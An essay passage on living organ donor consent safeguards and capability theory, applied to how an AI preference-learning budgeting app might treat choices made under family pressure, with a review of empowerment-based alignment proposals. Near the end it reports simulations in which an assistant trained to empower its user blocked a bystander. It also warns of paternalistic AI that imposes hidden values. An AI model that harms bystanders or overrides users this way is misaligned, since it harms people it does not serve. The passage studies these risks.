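In Britain, it is a crime to remove an organ from a living person for transplant without permission from a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority. The Authority's *Donation of solid organs and tissue for transplantation* (2023) requires an independent assessor to interview the donor and the recipient separately. The assessor cannot be the person who explained the operation to the donor, or have a connection with the donor or recipient that might cast doubt on the assessor's impartiality. The assessor normally also sees the pair together to observe how they interact.

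Further guidance from the Human Tissue Authority (2024) includes rules to protect the privacy of the donor's interview. The donor must spend some time alone with the assessor, and relatives may never interpret. In a video interview, the assessor can ask the donor to pan the device around the room to show that nobody else is there. The recipient may not stay on the call, even muted and with the camera off. The assessor reports to the Authority and does not share the report with the transplant team. The donor can withdraw at any time before surgeons remove the organ, and if she changes her mind during the interview, the assessor helps her tell the team. If a year passes without a transplant, an assessor telephones her to check that she still wants to go ahead.

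The Human Tissue Authority asks whether somebody has "overborne" the donor's will, so that she can no longer decide independently. If she is donating only because someone is pressing her to, her consent is not valid. Many donors also put pressure on themselves. The Authority tells assessors to discuss this but says it is unlikely to prevent approval.

The rule therefore treats other people's threats differently from the donor's own conscience. It leaves commitments in place by allowing a sister to donate if she could not live with herself after refusing. But it would also accept the choices of Hill's deferential wife, and of a woman who had never imagined that a wife could say no.

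American transplant centres must provide living donors with an independent advocate. Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues (2015) found that the rules did not clearly define the advocate's qualifications or duties, and that people interpreted them differently. An advocate at one hospital might therefore question a donor much more thoroughly than an advocate at another.

Many American centres also offer a medical excuse to a donor who wants to withdraw. The team tells the family only that she is not a suitable donor, so her relatives have no reason to blame her, which removes much of the role penalty for refusing. Some doctors and ethicists object to deceiving the patient, and an invented diagnosis could frighten the donor's relatives or remain in her medical records. "Not suitable" is at least close to the truth, since nobody should operate on a donor who does not want to donate. However, the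 excuse becomes less convincing as more families learn that hospitals use it.

### Whether the checks work

There is little evidence about how often these checks protect anyone. The Human Tissue Authority approved 1,115 living organ donations in 2024–25, but a count of approvals cannot show how many donors were under pressure, or how many people withdrew because an assessor gave them the chance. The high share of women among American donors does not show that advocates are failing either, because women may be more willing to give. A useful study would ask former donors and people who withdrew, in private and some years later, whether they had felt free to refuse.

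The checks also begin only after somebody has offered an organ. If a woman with kidney failure never asks her family for one, and her husband never considers offering, neither of them will meet an assessor. Better interviews would not help such women, who account for a good part of the gap if the Indian specialists are right.

### Securing the option and leaving its use to her

Nussbaum first considers what the woman who never asks could actually do. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each central capability and let people decide whether to use it. For instance, a government would make treatment for kidney failure available but would not force anyone to accept it.

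Bringing people up to Nussbaum's minimum takes more than opening a clinic. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) explain that whether a person can turn a resource into something she can do depends on what they call conversion factors. These can be personal, such as being able to read, or social or environmental, such as the duties of a wife or the distance to town. A bicycle gives someone in the Netherlands much more freedom than someone in a desert. Similarly, a free clinic does little for a woman whose mother-in-law will not let her leave the house. Ratti and Graves add that it is unclear how high the minimum should be, which matters a great deal to a ministry with a fixed budget.

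Nussbaum makes exceptions to her rule of leaving the choice open, most clearly for children. She supports compulsory schooling because a child who never learns to read will have fewer choices as an adult. This exception fits her reasons for the rule, but it means that she sometimes supports state compulsion.

Khader would begin by talking to the women. An aid worker who sees people living in ways that seem bad for them should treat that impression as a suspicion to investigate. The aid worker asks them what they are trying to protect and what would happen if they chose differently, and they decide together what to change. Suppose the women in one district turn down their brothers' kidneys. The aid worker might find that they value their own lives but refuse because their brothers would lose two months' wages by donating. In that case, paying those wages would help much more than encouraging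 self-respect.

Such conversations are slow, and the people who benefit from a custom may dominate them. A young wife is unlikely to say in front of her mother-in-law that she wants a kidney. Khader's method therefore needs something like the British private interview before any group discussion. The method also works better for a village or a clinic than for a system that must answer one person within seconds.

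### The charge of paternalism

Critics say both approaches let outsiders decide what is good for a woman who has not asked them. Even an aid worker who listens carefully has already chosen whose lives to investigate. Taxpayers may have to fund capabilities on Nussbaum's list that they do not value.

Nussbaum can reply that offering people something does not force them to accept it. She also points out that many traditional arrangements are themselves highly paternalistic towards women. If a husband's family decides whether his wife may see a doctor, not intervening leaves that decision with the family rather than with her.

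These are good replies to the charge of coercion, but they do not make the offer neutral. Once a village has a free clinic, neighbours may criticise a mother who does not go. The villagers also cannot spend the clinic's money on something they want more. Baber would give them cash and let them choose, which avoids the second problem. Whether a wife would then control the cash depends on her position at home, as the wage payments in Madhya Pradesh showed.

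The charge is more serious when the outsider is a company whose system advises millions of people. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should not align AI to people's combined preferences at all, because even coherent and locally accepted preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. Someone then has to decide which preferences are flaws, and a developer who disliked self-sacrifice could count a mother's devotion as one.

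Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI to support human flourishing, but they warn against paternalistic systems that contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as benevolent. Their solution is to rely on consent, so that users may authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals or choose one that simply does as they ask.

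Consent can justify a system in pressing a goal on someone, as when a man asks an app to nag him about exercise. It is less useful for a woman who has never thought her illness worth treating, since she has no reason to ask for reminders about it. A frightened woman may also let her husband choose the settings, and her consent would then have the same defect as her other choices. Designers still have to decide which options the system should show to a person who has asked for nothing.

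### Five rules for two mothers

Two hypothetical mothers, Asha and Meena, illustrate what these ideas would mean for a preference learner. They use the same budgeting app, and each has a chronic illness. Like the mother in the earlier example, each pays for her son's tutoring instead of her own treatment in nine months out of ten. Asha does so from conviction and would choose the same way if nobody were watching. Meena is afraid of her in-laws, and without that fear she would pay for tutoring in two months out of ten and treatment in the other eight.

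One way to compare rules is to count the months, out of ten, in which the money does not go where the mother would have sent it if she had not been afraid. The numbers are invented, and the count ignores how much each month of treatment matters.

| Rule | Months wrong for Asha | Months wrong for Meena | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the choices | 0 | 7 | Meena goes untreated |
| Impose an equal split | 4 | 3 | Overrides Asha and only partly helps Meena |
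| Keep offering treatment | 0 | 7 until the fear ends | Repeated offers may feel like criticism |
| Ask privately about reasons | 0 | 0 if she answers honestly and can act safely | Danger if someone else sees the question |
| Guarantee a minimum from outside the budget | 0 if she may decline | 0 if she can get to the clinic | Somebody has to pay |

**Following the choices** respects Asha completely and costs nothing to run. But it gives Meena's in-laws control of her health care, because the app carries out whatever they have frightened her into choosing.

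**Imposing an equal split** would mean that the app pays for five months of tutoring and five months of treatment. That is four months too few for Asha's son, by her own judgement, and three months too little treatment for Meena. The errors add up to seven months, the same total as when the app follows both women's choices. Any fixed number of tutoring months from two to nine gives the same total. A rule that treats the two women alike can only move the error from one to the other, so reducing the total requires either telling them apart or giving them more to spend.

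One advantage of an equal split is that Meena could tell her in-laws that the app had decided, much as a reluctant donor can let her family believe that the doctors turned her down. But her in-laws could then make her delete the app.

**Continuing to offer the declined option** requires only a little patience from Asha. Meena gains nothing at first, since she will keep refusing while she is afraid. She benefits later if her mother-in-law moves away while treatment is still on the list.

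The app has to make the offer without comment, and probably not every month. A message saying that Asha has declined treatment nine times would read as an accusation. Keeping the option visible also doesn't help if the clinic is too far away, and a mother who has never thought her illness worth treating may ignore the offer however often it appears.

**Ask privately about reasons.** This is the only one of the five rules that aims to distinguish the two women. If Meena says she is afraid, the app could look for a clinic she can visit during working hours. Asha would say she has made up her mind, and the app could stop raising the matter for a while.

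The app cannot detect who is holding the phone. A British assessor can ask a donor to show the room, but a written question stays on the screen for whoever picks up the phone next. Asking Meena whether anyone is stopping her from seeing a doctor could start a quarrel, even if she doesn't answer. Voice assistants have the same problem in a crowded house, and one that stores her answer might bring it up a month later in front of her husband.

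Suppose that getting help is worth 5 units to Meena, and that she would suffer a loss of 50 if her husband discovered the conversation. Let *p* be the chance that he does. Asking is worth the risk to her only if:

5 > 50*p*

The chance of discovery must therefore be below 10%. It could easily be higher on a phone that the whole family uses every evening. The calculation also assumes that she answers honestly. If she suspects that someone will read her reply, she will give the same answer as Asha, and her reply will increase the app's confidence in the wrong conclusion, that she is acting from conviction rather than fear.

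Even a well-kept secret may be a burden, as it may have been for some of the wives in Lusaka. An app could reduce these risks by waiting for the user to raise the subject, keeping no record of the answer, and giving everyone the number of a nurse who can see patients alone. Each precaution also reduces the information the app can collect.

**Guaranteeing a minimum of health and food** is the response closest to Nussbaum's. Suppose a public programme pays for both women's treatment, so that it no longer takes money from tutoring. Asha may well accept, because she believed that her son's education should come before her health, not that her health was worthless. If she declines, the programme has not overruled her. Meena's in-laws have less to complain about, because her appointments take no money from her son. If every mother in the district receives an appointment, Meena also has an excuse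 for going.

The rule does not help Meena if her in-laws will not let her leave the house. Her family may also give her less at dinner if they know the programme is giving her lunch, so that part of her food in effect goes to someone else. Above all, an app cannot supply the money. If it locked part of Asha's own budget for her health, it would still be imposing a split on her.

The app could instead reserve the money by default and let the user release it. That suits Asha, who can release it in a moment. But Meena's excuse depends on her in-laws believing that she cannot cancel, and they will soon find out that she can. A guarantee funded with outside money avoids this conflict, so the best response to Meena may come from a health ministry rather than the designers of her app.

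### Carrying out an instruction without treating it as evidence

The app can still follow Asha's and Meena's instructions. A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney at the donor's request does not conclude that the donor is better off with one kidney. The hospital acts on her consent and checks her remaining kidney at later appointments. A preference learner could likewise pay the tutor without changing its estimate of the mother's health needs.

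The app would need to keep one record of her instructions, which determine what it does with her money, and another of evidence about her welfare, such as test results or what she says about her pain. Her purchases belong in the welfare record only to the extent that she would have chosen differently if her welfare had been different.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose that a doctor's letter gives the app an 80% probability that treatment would do Meena a lot of good, which is odds of 4 to 1. The app then multiplies those odds by the following ratio each time she pays for tutoring:

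*P*(tutoring, if treatment would help her) ÷ *P*(tutoring, if it would not)

A designer who assumes that the mother chooses only for herself might put the top figure at 30% and the bottom one at 90%, which gives a ratio of one third. The probability that treatment would help her then falls to 57% after she pays the tutor for one month and to 31% after two, so two payments almost cancel the effect of the doctor's letter.

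But if her fear makes her pay for tutoring 90% of the time whether or not treatment would help, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 80% however many months she does so. Asha's choices may be slightly more informative than that, since she would probably choose treatment if she became very ill. If she would pay for tutoring 85% of the time when treatment would help and 90% of the time when it would not, two purchases would lower the probability only to 78%. Further purchases made for the same reason should count for less, because they mostly repeat information the app already has.

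In practice, the designer does not know these figures exactly, but the app can still avoid the worst mistake by keeping treatment on the list, telling both women about a free clinic if one opens, and never describing tutoring as the option that is best for them. It should also let the user see and correct what it has recorded about her welfare, because a secret file would contain the kind of hidden assumptions that Laukkonen and colleagues warn about. On a shared phone, however, Meena's husband may be able to see anything she can.

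Obeying instructions can do harm in the long run. Ruan warns that an AI acting for someone may pursue the goal she has stated while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. If the app signed a three-year contract with the tutor to get a discount, it would be following Asha's instruction, but she would find it much harder to change her mind if she became seriously ill in the second year.

### What researchers have proposed and tried

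Several recent proposals would change the system's goal. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a system judged only on how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they want. One alternative is to measure what people are able to do.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes counting how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, given what she knows and how others behave. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the idea and cite Sen's capability approach as their inspiration. Their system does not try to guess what a person actually wants. It considers many goals she might have and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. Call this chance *C*, with a discount for delay. Her power is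 then:

*I* = log₂(the sum of *C*^ζ over all her possible goals)

The number ζ, which they suggest setting at 2, makes reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Suppose that the only goals are tutoring and treatment, that there is no delay, and that either mother could certainly get tutoring. Asha could also certainly get treatment if she wanted it, so her power is log₂(1 + 1), or 1. If Meena's in-laws would stop her from getting treatment half the time, her power is log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.32. The measure therefore gives different scores to two women who buy the same things. It would also count treatment as an option for a woman who had never thought of wanting it.

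The formula for combining people's power favours those who have least. Let *I* again be one person's power, and let ξ set how strongly the formula favours the weak:

*P* = −log₂(the sum of 2^(−ξ*I*) over all the people)

Suppose ξ is 1, and a husband can be sure of reaching any of four goals while his wife can be sure of only one. Total power is then −log₂(1/4 + 1), or about −0.32. Giving the husband a fifth goal raises it by 0.06, but giving the wife a second raises it by 0.74, so a system with this objective would have a strong reason to help her first.

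The measure depends on a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal, and Heitzig and Potham assume the system already has this model. If designers trained it on Asha's and Meena's purchases alone, it would make the same predictions for both women, so the measure would no longer distinguish them. The measure also counts all goals equally, so replacing a clinic with an extra brand of biscuit need not change a person's score. Nussbaum's list is meant to prevent this. Ratti and Graves observe that not every added capability is worth having, since the ability to become a hitman, for example, does not help anyone to flourish. Heitzig and Potham avoid such a list because it is hard to compile and would require the system to understand much more about what goals mean to people. Their paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

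Researchers have already built simpler assistants of this kind, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much influence a person's actions have on what happens next. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes one from 2020 that was designed to increase the variety of outcomes a person could reach. Another, from 2024, estimated a person's influence with a method that works in larger environments. Neither assistant had to infer what the person wanted. However, influence over events is not the same as health, and it can vary by setting, so a woman who has a great deal of influence in her kitchen may have none at the clinic.

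An assistant that gives its user more influence may also take influence away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) tested this in small simulated grid worlds, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to clear or block the way. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's influence with what it was under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids.

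Those percentages can't be applied to real families, since moving boxes around a grid is very unlike sharing a household budget, but the same mechanism could easily operate at home. If a husband's assistant books the family's only car for his errands every morning, his wife cannot get to her appointments, even though nobody told the assistant to obstruct her. Yang and colleagues also found that the damage depended heavily on the assistant's objective and did not always grow with its abilities. Designers could therefore include the wife's influence in the objective, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does.

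Another group of proposals still relies on people's values but records more about them. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking of options cannot represent people's reasons, for example that someone looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. They want systems to use "thick models of value", which would represent such reasons and help to distinguish a considered change of mind from one caused by outside pressure.

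With a thick model, the app could record that Asha puts tutoring first because her son has exams in June, and mention treatment again in July. A bare record of nine choices in ten would not show when to raise it. Meena's reasons would be just as useful, but she would have to disclose them, and a thick model would not make that safe. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

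Other proposals are further from a working assistant. Ratti and Graves use capabilities to audit medical AI, not to train it, while *Positive Alignment* sets out a research programme. An audit may be easier to start with, because auditors don't need a formula for human freedom to ask whether a particular clinic's system leaves women with fewer real options. They would have to privately interview the women the clinic serves and those who stopped coming.
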